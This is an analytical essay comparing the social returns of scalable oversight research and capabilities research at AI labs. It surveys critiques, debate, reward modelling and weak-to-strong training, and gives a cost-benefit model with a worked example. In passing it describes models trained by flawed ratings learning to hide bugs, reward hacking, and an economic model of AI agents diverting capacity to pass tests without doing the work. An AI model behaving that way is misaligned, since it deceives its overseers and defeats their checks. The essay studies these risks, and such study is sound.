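# Scalable oversight research and capabilities research inside an AI lab: which has the higher social return at the margin

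## What counts as scalable oversight research, and what as capabilities research?

Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems reliably when people cannot easily judge the systems' work unaided. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it faster or more cheaply. Both are done at the companies that train frontier AI models, the most capable models of the day. These companies, usually called labs, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and they spend most of their research effort on capabilities. A lab can put an additional researcher or newly available computing power into either kind of work. People disagree about which use does society more good, partly because the boundary between the two is not always clear.

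### The unreliable rating

Suppose an engineer asks a model for a program, gets back ten thousand lines, and has an afternoon to check them. She can run the program and read parts of it, but she cannot establish that the whole thing does what she asked, or that it is safe to run. Labs use judgments like hers to train the models, so her mistakes can affect more than this one program.

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a version close to the one behind ChatGPT. A model produces several answers to the same request, and paid raters score them. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the raters' rankings. The first model is then trained over many rounds to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, so a modest number of human judgements can steer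 a very large amount of training. The procedure works because judging an answer is usually quicker than writing one. But it pushes the model towards what raters approve of, which matches good work only as long as the raters can recognise good work. If they regularly miss a certain kind of bug, training does not discourage it, and if a hidden bug scores better than an admitted one, training encourages the model to hide bugs.

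In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues imagine a future model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. Human raters could not tell whether the code follows the user's intentions, whether the model's answers about it are honest, or whether the code is dangerous to run.

A judge may rate an AI's work badly because it is beyond her skill or because there is too much of it to read. Definitions of scalable oversight differ in which of these problems they emphasize. Dario Amodei and colleagues (2016) focused on making good use of limited human attention. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) emphasizes skill, describing the problem as supervising systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) add distrust,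 describing a weak but trusted judge who wants useful work from a powerful model that she has no grounds to trust.

In practice, the quantity of AI-written code seems to have become a problem before its difficulty did. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and quotes an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code any more. It argues that volume threatens to overwhelm human review long before the code becomes too difficult for experts to follow.

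### How the methods try to repair the rating

In the example of the engineer and her ten thousand lines, the engineer is the judge. Most of the methods change what she sees before she gives her rating, but one changes what a model can learn from a rating that is partly wrong.

The simplest method is the AI-written critique. A model reads the program and writes comments, each attached to a quoted passage, and the judge checks the serious-looking ones before she rates the program. In an example from McAleese and colleagues, a function should open files only inside one directory, and the code tests whether the file's path begins with that directory's name. The critic model writes that a directory with a similar name, or a link that leads elsewhere, would get past the test. A tired reviewer could easily miss this flaw but can confirm it quickly once she sees the right line. To train the critic,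 OpenAI paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in model-written code and describe each one, which gave the critic known flaws to find. The approach builds on *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), which found that people noticed more flaws when they could read a model's critiques. Critics also report bugs that don't exist, which wastes the judge's time and can mislead her.

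In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed instead that two AI systems answer a question, such as whether the program is safe to run, and take turns making short statements until the judge picks a winner. Only one can win, so training rewards each for exposing the other's errors. The debaters show the judge only the passages in dispute, so she never has to read the whole program. Suppose they disagree about the result of a deterministic program after a million steps. One debater states the result at the end and at the halfway point, and the other picks the half that contains the error. The first then states the result at the midpoint of that half, and so on. Each exchange halves the disputed stretch, so after about twenty exchanges (2^20 is a little over a million) a single step remains, and the judge can check it herself.

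Irving and colleagues describe the gain from debate using complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited time who checks answers directly can handle problems in the class NP. If both debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that theorists believe is much larger. They stress that this is an analogy. With human judges, the method depends on their claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and only experiments can show where that holds. Recchia and colleagues worry, for instance, about a judge who already expects the model to be right.

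*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes recursive reward modelling, in which trained assistants help the judge rate programs. The lab first trains the assistants on small jobs that she can rate alone, such as summarising one module or finding every place where the program handles a password. She then uses their reports to rate whole programs, and those ratings train a more capable model, which can help her rate something larger still. Each assistant's job has to be easier than the job it helps to judge. The paper leaves open whether the early assistants' mistakes grow or shrink as the process repeats. Also, if no assistant checks some aspect of the program, the next model can get that aspect wrong without lowering its rating.

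In iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) describe in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, the judge answers a hard question by splitting it into smaller ones. For example, "Does this program leak passwords?" becomes "Which functions read a password?" and "Where does each one send it?" Copies of the current model answer the smaller questions, and the judge combines their answers. The model then trains to produce the combined answer in one step. This makes its copies better helpers, so the judge can take on a harder question. Leike and colleagues regard their own scheme as a variant that uses rewards instead of answers to imitate. The 2018 experiments used toy puzzles and a hand-coded algorithm in place of the person, so they leave open whether people can break up questions about real programs this way.

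Weak-to-strong training leaves the judge's ratings as poor as they are. The hope of Burns and colleagues is that a model able to write complicated code also represents, somewhere inside it, whether the code does what the user asked. Flawed ratings might then draw that knowledge out rather than teach the model to copy the flaws. They tested the idea by letting a small model play the judge and training a much stronger one on its labels. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

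PGR = (strong model's score with weak labels − weak judge's score) / (strong model's score with correct labels − weak judge's score)

A value of 0 means that the strong model did no better than its judge, and a value of 1 means that the judge's errors did not reduce the strong model's performance. Researchers differ on whether this approach counts as scalable oversight. Burns and colleagues contrast it with scalable oversight, which they define as improving the human's own supervision, while Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, include it. The broader definition better suits a comparison with capabilities research, since a lab can fund either approach to the same problem.

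The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) adds process reward models, which score each intermediate step of a task. It says it is too early to rank them against debate and recursive reward modelling for AI agents in production.

Apart from weak-to-strong training, these methods assume that checking work is easier than producing it, and for code that assumption is now in dispute. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, argues that coding agents can easily generate complex candidate programs, and that checking them reliably is harder. By contrast, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that OpenAI's automated code reviewer caught a large share of known serious bugs using a small fraction of the output budget that writing the code took. I think the two findings are compatible, because finding some bugs is a different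 task from certifying that none remain.

The OpenAI test covered only bugs that people had already identified, so it is evidence about finding bugs. A reward signal needs something closer to the certificate, because during training the model will learn to exploit whatever the check misses.

### Capabilities research, and why the line blurs

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) defines capabilities research as any work that aims to make AI systems "generally better at any sort of task", such as building more efficient language models or better reinforcement learning algorithms. It puts debate and RLHF in a separate category, "alignment capabilities", for new methods of training models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Tests of whether those methods work belong to a third category, "alignment science". Anthropic acknowledges that people in AI safety often argue about whether RLHF,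 which also makes money, "really" was safety research, but says that it was.

The amplification paper already shows the reason for the argument. Christiano and colleagues want a training signal for tasks that people cannot judge, both to let AI systems perform new tasks and to let people specify complicated goals more accurately. If the judge becomes able to tell good ten-thousand-line programs from bad ones, the lab can use her ratings to train its model to stop hiding bugs. It can also use the same ratings to train the model to write better programs, and sell the result.

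Work on critics for code shows the overlap. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic to give feedback that would help a fixed code-writing model correct its mistakes. Rounds of critique and revision raised results on coding benchmarks by up to 106% in relative terms. The Qwen Team found that better-designed checks suppressed reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) and improved benchmark results. Some of this usefulness is deliberate. Leike and colleagues wanted aligned training to be no worse in cost or performance, so that nobody would have a reason to skip it.

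Capabilities research can also improve oversight. McAleese and colleagues found that larger models missed fewer planted bugs even without special training as critics, although they roughly extrapolated that matching the trained critic this way would take about 30 times the pre-training compute. So a lab that only scales up its models still gets somewhat better reviewers.

OpenAI's code reviewer is hard to classify as either scalable oversight or capabilities research. It checks every proposed code change inside the company, and Trębacz and colleagues present it as a safeguard against bugs that a model introduces by accident or on purpose. It is also a product feature that a manager with no interest in safety might have ordered. The same underlying model writes and reviews code, so improving it at one task may well improve it at the other. Bodkin and colleagues say that no one has documented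 a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production. That may be true of debate, but OpenAI's reviewer seems to be a counterexample unless AI-written critiques don't count as such a protocol.

The workable rule is to sort projects by purpose and count their side effects separately. A project that aims at better supervision and also makes models more capable is oversight research with a capability spillover. Purpose is an imperfect guide, since motives are mixed and the label "safety" makes work look good. Sorting by effect would be worse, because if oversight research meant only work that makes AI safer on balance, it would win any comparison by definition.

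### Private return, social return and the margin

The private return on a piece of work is what the lab itself gains from it. The social return is what everyone gains, less what everyone loses, including effects that the lab neither pays for nor receives payment for. As a sum:

social return = private return + gains to everyone else − losses to everyone else

The lab's private return from a code reviewer includes saved engineering hours, fewer failures and revenue from customers. The social return excludes customers' fees, because the lab's gain is their loss, but includes the value they get from safer software. It also includes any reduction in the chance that a flawed or sabotaged change ends up in a model that harms outsiders, and subtracts any harm from more capable models arriving before others are ready for them.

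Research can have a negative return for the lab and a positive one for the world. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for what developers give up to make a system safe, often some performance, and observe that a higher tax gives developers more incentive to proceed unsafely. For example, an oversight method that slows training but catches rare, disastrous faults may be a loss for the lab even though the world gains a lot from it.

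The comparison also concerns the next researcher-year, or the next percentage point of a lab's compute, rather than the average one. If twenty people already work on code critics and have dealt with the common bugs, their average contribution may be very high while a twenty-first person would add little. The next person can also add more than the average, for example when a team is one person short of being able to run experiments with human judges. A field's past achievements are therefore weak evidence about where the next person should go.

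### Who faces the choice

A researcher with offers from both kinds of team controls only her own labour. She can choose her project and, to some extent, push for its results to influence what the lab releases. She does not decide how many posts there are, and the lab may fill the one she turns down.

A research manager can reassign whole teams and, often more importantly, compute. The manager can also decide whether a failed review delays a release and whether the lab publishes a method. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally did not publish its capabilities work, to avoid speeding up progress elsewhere. The manager cannot control how rival labs respond.

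A regulator can bind several labs at once, and a funder can pay for work that no lab finds profitable. Bodkin and colleagues discuss measures that include caps on the compute used for capabilities research and a compulsory delay before a lab may use a new model for its own AI research. They themselves propose an audit in which staff must explain AI-written work to independent auditors without AI help. If the staff cannot, development of that work stops. A compute cap is hard to apply because somebody has to decide which projects count as capabilities research, and the line is blurred. The lab knows most about its projects, but a cap would give it a strong incentive to classify the code reviewer as safety research.

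## How can the social returns of the two be compared?

A critic that catches sabotaged code mainly makes a catastrophe less likely, while a training trick that halves the cost of a model mainly makes powerful systems arrive sooner. Comparing their social returns requires expressing both effects in one unit, such as dollars, and leaving out whatever would have happened anyway.

### One formula for both kinds of work

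For any piece of research, let

V = k(L·s + g·a)

*V* is the social return on the work before subtracting the cost of its staff and computers. The work lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe by *s*, and a catastrophe would cause society a loss of *L*, so the work prevents an expected loss of *L*·*s*. The work also makes capabilities arrive *a* days sooner, and each of those days is worth *g*. The counterfactual share, *k*, is the fraction of these effects that would not have happened without the work. If other people would have achieved nine tenths of them anyway, *k* is 0.1.

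For an oversight project, a is the capability spillover. For a capabilities project, s is zero by convention, because s measures safety at a given level of capability. It therefore excludes safety gains that come from greater capability, such as larger models being better at finding bugs. Paul Christiano, a co-author of the debate and amplification papers, gives the reason for this in a comment on *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He argues that what matters is how safe AI systems are once they can do serious harm. Very clever systems may understand that they should not kill people, but making systems clever sooner gains nothing in that respect, because the less clever ones were never going to kill anyone.

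Any effect of speed on risk therefore belongs in g, which has two parts:

g = b − L·r

Here b is the ordinary benefit of having the capabilities a day sooner, such as earlier medicines or cheaper software. The other part, r, is the rise in the probability of catastrophe from having a day less to prepare. Subtracting the lost preparation time from s as well would count it twice.

Because L is so large, even a tiny r can make g negative, and r could have either sign. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites work by Aschenbrenner and Trammell suggesting that faster growth may get humanity through a dangerous period more quickly. By contrast, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *A note about differential technological development* that safety research lacks time more than anything else.

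The formula is a linear approximation, so it suits a researcher or a team better than a whole field. It also applies the same share, k, to both effects, but a product team might soon have found a critic's commercial benefits anyway, while nobody else would have done the safety work. If the shares differ greatly, each term needs its own.

### If an earlier day is a gain, and if it is a loss

Suppose an oversight project and a capabilities project compete for the same people. The oversight project returns k(L·s + g·a) and the capabilities project returns K·g·A, where k, s and a describe the oversight project and K and A describe the capabilities project.

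Suppose first that g is positive, so that society gains when capabilities arrive sooner. Oversight then has the higher return if

s > g(K·A/k − a)/L

With equal counterfactual shares, this reduces to s > g(A − a)/L. The oversight team must remove enough risk to make up for the days of progress society loses by not employing the same people on capabilities. Spillovers into capabilities count in the team's favour here, because a critic that also makes the model a better programmer brings forward valuable progress. Any oversight project that does not add to the risk is also better than doing nothing.

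If g is negative, capabilities research does harm on balance. Even an oversight project that removes no risk does less harm than capabilities research if k·a is smaller than K·A, which means that the project speeds capabilities up less. This is a very low standard, because doing no research would also meet it, and would do less harm than an oversight project that removed no risk.

To be better than the holiday, the oversight team needs

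s > −g·a/L

The counterfactual share drops out of this condition because multiplying a return by a positive fraction cannot change its sign. If somebody else would have done an oversight project anyway, that is a reason to think the project matters less, whether its effect is good or bad. It cannot turn a harmful project into a useful one, but it can change whether an oversight project beats capabilities work.

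So a person who thinks g is negative can rank oversight above capabilities research and still advise a friend against joining a lab's oversight team. For the researcher, "doing nothing" may mean taking a job outside AI, while for the manager it may mean leaving a post empty or using the chips to serve customers.

### Subtracting the harm or improving the balance

In the same LessWrong discussion, Christiano proposed judging safety research by

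safety progress − X × acceleration of timelines

where X is a rate of exchange between the two. The formula above has the same shape. Dividing V by k·L leaves s + (g/L)·a, so X equals −g/L, the amount of catastrophe risk that is as bad as one day's acceleration. Christiano's minus sign presupposes that acceleration is harmful. If g is positive, X is negative and acceleration adds to the score.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposes a different test. In their example, a researcher wants to improve on model A's score on some measure of safety. Model B scores higher on safety and has the same general capabilities as A, while model C scores higher on both. They regard B as the clearer improvement, because a more capable model can be either safer or more dangerous. They ask researchers to measure a method's effects on both safety and capabilities, and to show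 that it improves the balance between the two or, loosely speaking, the ratio. They advise more cautious researchers to avoid capability spillovers as far as possible.

Their example is anomaly detection, the ability of a model to notice an input unlike those it trained on. More accurate image classifiers also tend to detect anomalies better, so a method counts as a safety advance only if it detects anomalies better than its accuracy would predict. A code critic's performance must likewise be adjusted for the size of its model.

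Christiano tests the ratio by comparing two projects. One produces 10 units of safety and 1 unit of capabilities, and the other produces 1 unit of safety and no capabilities. Each unit is an advance that takes a similar amount of labour to find, and the comparison makes sense only if both projects cost the same. He thinks the first project is better. If one unit of capabilities undoes X units of safety, then by his rule the first project scores 10 − X and the second scores 1, so the first is better as long as X is below 9.

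A literal ratio gives the opposite answer. The first project scores 10, and the second scores infinity because it produces no capabilities. Even a project that produced a thousandth of a unit of safety and no capabilities would beat the first. The ratio also ignores scale. A project that produces 100 units of safety and 10 of capabilities scores the same as one that produces 10 and 1, though the larger project does ten times as much net good if X is below 10 and ten times as much net harm if X is above 10.

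Hendrycks and Mazeika may have meant the ratio more loosely, as saying that a project should improve the field's overall balance. But then the result depends on how bad the balance was before. Suppose the field has so far produced 20 units of capabilities for each unit of safety. A project that produces 5 units of capabilities and 1 of safety improves the balance, but if X is 1, it scores −4 on Christiano's subtraction and society would be better off without it. The subtraction is the better account of what makes research worth doing.

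In the LessWrong thread, Hendrycks replies that a better ratio is the underlying goal but a poor policy for making decisions. He prefers that researchers aim for minimal spillovers, because they are uncertain, face competition and large incentives to make models more capable, and reason towards the answers they want. Philosophers call this the difference between a criterion of rightness, which settles what makes an action right, and a decision procedure, which people follow when they choose. Suppose a lab researcher estimates that her project yields 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities, when the truth is 2 and 3. With X at 1, she expects a score of 9, but the true score is −1. A rule against spillovers would have stopped her, and she could have checked whether her project complied by running ordinary capability benchmarks.

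Christiano answered that the question should be quantitative, and that he had not seen reasonable rough calculations to support so much emphasis on spillovers. For scalable oversight, a strict ban on spillovers would rule out much of the field, including projects that look like Christiano's 10 and 1, because a method that works will often make the models more useful too. One commenter on Soares's post raised this difficulty and said they were confused about whether to work on such methods. A milder rule seems easier to defend, in which researchers do the subtraction but distrust the result when the person doing it has a stake in the project.

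Christiano agrees with Hendrycks and Mazeika about one kind of project. None of them favours deliberately advancing capabilities in order to study the safety of stronger models sooner. Christiano points out that the spillover into capabilities is much larger when researchers aim for it, and that much of the research that needs stronger models can wait until they exist. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that many neglected safety problems can already be studied, and that the rest of the field will advance capabilities anyway.

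### Differential technological development

Both rules descend from differential technological development, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2002. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, quotes his definition, which amounts to slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that make other technologies less hazardous. According to *Differential progress*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, Bostrom offered it as an alternative to slowing down technology as a whole. The order in which technologies arrive matters because a way of checking AI-written code helps most if it exists before anyone relies on code that people cannot check, just as a vaccine helps most if it exists before the pathogen spreads.

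In the formula, the advice is to prefer work with a large s for each day of a. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite Bostrom in saying that safety researchers can "differentially" improve safety, and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) calls a model of moving compute between safety and capability "a quantitative form of differential technological development". Bostrom's definition cannot settle a case such as 10 and 1 against 1 and 0 because it lacks a rate of exchange, which Christiano's X supplies.

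Nielsen finds it hard to say which technologies qualify. A missile shield seems defensive, but a country that has one may be readier to strike first. The most awkward case for AI is in Bostrom's own paper, which lists superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting because it would help against other dangers, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. By that reasoning, capabilities research was itself risk-reducing work. Bostrom was in effect assuming that r is negative, so that earlier arrival lowers the total risk. Nielsen suspects that few people today would classify work on superintelligence that way. People have to estimate the sign of g before they can apply the slogan. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues also ask when and how anyone could put the idea into effect.

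Soares uses the idea to attack a common defence of lab safety work, that a project advances alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) more than it advances capabilities. In his toy model, alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year chunks. The other 100 form four strands, each of which takes 25 years however many people join in. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, a project that brings it forward by two years is fatal, even if the project also completes all 900 parallel person-years.

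No fixed X can describe this model, because there is a year to spare: the first year of acceleration does no harm, and one more day loses everything. But nobody knows where that threshold lies. If it is equally likely to fall on any day in a 20-year span, each day of acceleration adds a 1 in 7,300 chance of arriving too early, or about 0.014 percentage points. For a team that moves the date by a few days, the expected harm per day is therefore constant, though high. One reader asked Soares for numbers of this kind, arguing that almost every action affects timelines a little and that other effects often far outweigh this one.

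*Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities* discusses a more recent proposal, by Greenblatt and Stastny, to apply Bostrom's idea within capabilities research. They want to speed up the skills that AI systems need for safety research, such as sound reasoning about questions that have no answer key, relative to more dangerous skills. Such a project has a large a, and its supporters hope for a larger gain through s. The post's author is sceptical, arguing that AI systems lack much the same skills for capabilities research as for safety research, so it would be hard to improve one without the other. The author also argues that a lab could hand safety research over to AI systems only if it could trust them, which better reasoning would not ensure, and that the project would leave less time for work that needs calendar time, such as campaigning for a pause in AI development.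 The author does not claim to know that the proposal would do net harm, and objects mainly that it takes on risks which equally promising work avoids.

### A worked example

Christiano's complaint about missing calculations is fair, and a rough calculation is easy to set up, though every input is an assumption. Two inputs are his guesses, which he described as a rough argument from first principles. He guessed that 10 percent more people on capabilities work would speed up progress by about 3 percent, because researchers get in each other's way and progress also depends on compute. He also guessed that if 10 percent of researchers worked on safety and ignored spillovers entirely, they would speed up progress by less than 1 percent.

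| Input | Assumed value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the field | 10,000 researchers | Assumption |
| Team to place | 1,000 people for one year | Assumption, 10 percent of the field |
| Speed-up if they do capabilities research (A) | 3 percent, about 11 days | Assumption, Christiano's guess |
| Speed-up if they do oversight research (a) | At most 1 percent, about 3.7 days | Assumption, Christiano's guess |
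| Value of a day (g) | $27 billion | Pure assumption, about $10 trillion a year |
| Loss from a catastrophe (L) | $3,300 trillion | Assumption: Jones's $10 million per American life, times 330 million people |
| Counterfactual shares (k and K) | Equal, then 0.1 and 0.5 | Assumption |

The days come from multiplying each percentage by 365. On capabilities, the team brings progress forward by 10.95 days, worth $296 billion. On oversight, its spillover of 3.65 days is worth $99 billion. The gap is $197 billion, and the oversight team has to make it up by reducing risk:

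s = $197 billion / $3,300 trillion ≈ 0.00006

That is 0.006 percentage points, or about one chance in 17,000. It comes to roughly $600 for each American, which is what someone who values her life at $10 million would pay to avoid a risk of death that size. Christiano's 1 percent is an upper limit on the spillover, so the true figure may be smaller, which would raise the requirement when days are valuable. With no spillover, the requirement would be 0.009 percentage points.

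Counterfactual shares matter more than that. Suppose that only a tenth of the oversight team's effect is additional, against half of the capabilities team's. Capabilities research then returns 0.5 × $296 billion, or $148 billion. To match that, the oversight team has to produce ten times as much before the discount, or $1,478 billion. Its spillover supplies $99 billion. The remaining $1,380 billion requires a risk cut of about 0.042 percentage points, or one chance in 2,400, which is seven times the earlier figure.

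The smaller the baseline risk, the larger the fraction of it these cuts represent. Jones uses a baseline extinction risk of 1 percent. The oversight team would have to remove about 1/170 of that risk with equal shares, or 1/24 with the unequal ones. He also cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimates were 5 or 10 percent. If the risk is 5 percent, the team would have to remove about 1/840 of it with equal shares, or 1/120 with the unequal ones.

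If each earlier day instead costs society $27 billion, capabilities research loses $296 billion, while an oversight team that removes no risk loses at most $99 billion. Oversight therefore has the higher return even when it doesn't reduce the risk. With the full spillover, it has to cut the risk by 0.003 percentage points before it is better than doing nothing.

The sign of g could easily change. If we treat the $27 billion as the ordinary benefit b, dividing it by L shows that g becomes negative once arriving a day sooner adds more than about 0.0008 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, or 0.3 percentage points for a year. The smoothed version of Soares's toy model gave a daily increase about 17 times as large. Someone who gives that model even moderate weight will therefore put g below zero, while someone who thinks an extra year of preparation would change little can still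 put it above zero.

The $27 billion figure may be too generous to capabilities research. In Growiec and Prettner (2025), *The Economics of p(doom)*, a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would accept a one-off extinction risk at the moment of AI takeover only if it were below 0.28 percent. The figures in the table imply that arrival just one year earlier is worth slightly more risk than that. But Jones reports finding in earlier work that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality.

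### What the money figures leave out

The $3,300 trillion figure counts only American lives. Valuing each of about 8 billion lives at $10 million would raise L to $80,000 trillion and lower the first break-even from 0.006 to about 0.00025 percentage points. The value of a day would then also have to include gains abroad, so the break-even would fall by less. Jones's baseline also gives no weight to future generations. Any such weight would raise L, and he notes that L would also rise if AI made people's remaining lives much better. A catastrophe that left some people alive and one in which people survived but lost control of their future would each need a separate figure.

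The value of a day in this example is not based on evidence. A proper estimate would include the lives saved by earlier medicines and the workers who lose their jobs. It would also account for who receives the gains, since a sum in dollars treats a rich person's dollar and a poor person's as equal.

The 11-day estimate is also less reliable than it looks. Christiano made his guesses while ChatGPT was new, before AI systems wrote most of the labs' code, and an additional researcher may now speed up progress by more or less than he supposed. Whether the lead lasts depends on why progress accelerates. If it accelerates because more capable models do research faster, the lead stays at 11 days. If it accelerates for outside reasons, such as a growing supply of chips, the lead shrinks to five and a half days by the time the pace has doubled.

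Salaries cancel out of the comparison because the same 1,000 people draw them either way, but compute may not. If the capabilities team would use more chips than the oversight team, the value of the saved chips in some other use counts as a benefit of oversight research.

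## What does society gain or lose when capabilities arrive sooner?

The worked example valued getting capabilities a day earlier first at $27 billion and then at minus $27 billion, with no evidence for either figure. A lab's profits are a poor guide to the social value because other people receive much of the gain and bear most of the risk.

### Gains the lab cannot keep and losses it does not pay

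Economists usually expect companies to do too little research because much of the benefit goes to others. A programmer who pays $200 a month for a model that saves her $1,000 worth of time gains $800 that the lab doesn't receive. Other developers learn from the model what is possible, even when the lab publishes nothing. If the model helps a drug company find a treatment six months sooner, most of the benefit goes to patients.

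Other effects push the private return above the social return. A lab that releases a model two weeks before a rival's equally good one may keep customers worth $100 million. Society gains two weeks' use of the model, and the rest of the $100 million is the rival's loss. If four labs each spend $50 million finding the same training trick, society spends $200 million on something it could have had for $50 million. A lab also cannot lose more than it is worth, however much a catastrophe harms everyone else.

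The reward for moving faster may grow as AI becomes more dangerous. According to the summary *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a lab that starts a year behind stays about a year behind while progress is steady. If AI systems begin to improve themselves and progress accelerates sharply, the first lab to reach that point could end up many effective years ahead, which gives every lab more reason to race.

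Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, derives one gap between private and social return in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026). In the model, firms buy AI capacity and let an AI agent divide it between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing performance tests without doing the job. The owners cannot enforce how the agent divides it. As agents across the economy divert more capacity, a common loss that destroys part of everyone's output becomes more likely.

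Each owner buys capacity until another unit costs as much as the profit it brings, and takes wages and the risk of a common loss as given. But when all firms buy another unit, wages and risk both change. Starting from the amount that owners choose, one more unit everywhere changes human welfare by

β(y₁ − μ) + β(y₂ − y₁) + β·Δ·ln ρ

Here β is the weight people put on the future, and μ is the owner's extra profit as a share of output. The proportional rise in output is y₁ once wages have adjusted, and y₂ once the risk has adjusted too. Δ is the increase in the probability of a common loss, and ρ is the fraction of output that survives one.

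The wage term, y₁ − μ, is negative because expansion bids up wages. Higher wages make useful work less profitable, since it needs labour, so the agents divert more. The incentive term, y₂ − y₁, is negative because a higher chance of the common loss reduces the expected profit from useful work but not the reward for passing tests. The last term, the added risk itself, is negative because ρ is below 1. All three signs hold as long as each unit of diversion, by raising risk, induces less than one further unit of diversion. In Pinter's illustration, owners install 1 unit of capacity when about 0.86 would be best for society.

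The result can reverse when there are two sectors. If AI capacity grows in the factories that make consumer devices, software can become relatively scarce. Its price then rises, and the agents in software firms return to useful work. Pinter models investment in capacity rather than research, and he has little evidence on the size of the gap. He asked frontier AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central answers implied little diversion and little added risk for now.

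One of his extensions resembles a lab's choice between oversight and capabilities. If all firms spend more on checking their agents while keeping the same capacity, welfare may not rise, because higher wages offset part of the effect. But a small coordinated shift of spending from capacity to checking can raise welfare.

### How much extinction risk would be worth taking?

Pinter's common loss leaves survivors. The standard treatment of extinction is by the economist Charles Jones, whose estimate of the value of a life supplied L in the worked example. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) starts from the value of an additional year of life to an average American, about $250,000, or about six times annual consumption of about $40,000. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction in each year of use. The expected loss from a year of use is then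 1 percent of six years' consumption, or 6 percent of one year's consumption. This is less than the 10 percent gain, so the year of use is worthwhile.

As people get richer, another year of life becomes worth more relative to another dollar. The gamble stops being worthwhile when the value of a year of life rises from six years' consumption to ten. How soon that happens depends on γ, the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly the benefit of additional consumption declines. At γ = 1, consumption has to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries an accumulated extinction risk of about one in three. At γ = 2, people should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is up 57 percent and the accumulated risk is 4 percent. If the annual risk is 2 percent, they should never start. Jones describes these risk rates as completely made up and uses them to show how sensitive the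 answer is.

In a second model, all the risk comes at once, when society adopts AI. The table shows the largest extinction risk a planner would accept.

| Curvature γ | Growth of 10 percent a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10 percent and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite consumption adds little when γ is 2 or 3, because well-being then has a ceiling and rich people are already near it. A lower death rate, however, can offset extinction risk directly. This contrast is sharper when the future is discounted much less. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the extinction risk worth accepting then falls to 3.1 percent if AI does not lengthen lives, and rises to 91 percent if it halves the death rate.

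These cutoffs compare having AI with never having it, so they do not measure the value of getting it a day sooner. Jones notes that it may be best to wait while safety work can still lower the risk. His second model can also be used to value a delay. With γ at 2 and 10 percent growth, delaying adoption by a year is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.2 percentage points, or 0.65 points if AI would also halve the death rate. Both thresholds assume that the initial risk is small, and they fall as it grows. So a society that would accept a 29 percent risk of extinction rather than go without AI should still wait a year to reduce that risk by one percentage point.

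Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to cover pauses. An error in the original code affected the results on how long to pause. With the code that replaced it in 2025, a pause was best in some cases.

In his later paper on how much to spend on reducing AI risk, Jones compares the problem with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of its GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. Many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least that high, so he suggests that spending on a similar scale could be worthwhile.

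### Could arriving sooner lower the risk?

Jones's planner can stay safe by doing without AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that stopping progress is not safe if dangerous technology already exists. A world that stopped now would keep its nuclear weapons and might never develop a good defence against engineered pandemics.

They separate state risk, which builds up for as long as the world remains at a given level of technology, from transition risk, which comes from the step to the next level. If state risk is 0.1 percent a year, a hundred years in a vulnerable condition bring a total risk of about 10 percent, and getting through in fifty years roughly halves it. Speed doesn't change transition risk if it only brings the same dangerous experiment forward, but it raises the risk if running many experiments at once is more dangerous than running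 them one after another. *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on the paper, quotes their conclusion that some growth is always safer than none as long as there is any state risk.

Aschenbrenner and Trammell expect richer societies to give up more consumption for safety, so that risk first rises with technology and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Faster growth brings the decline in risk sooner. They acknowledge that acceleration could still raise the total risk if policy fails badly enough, or if acceleration itself adds enough danger.

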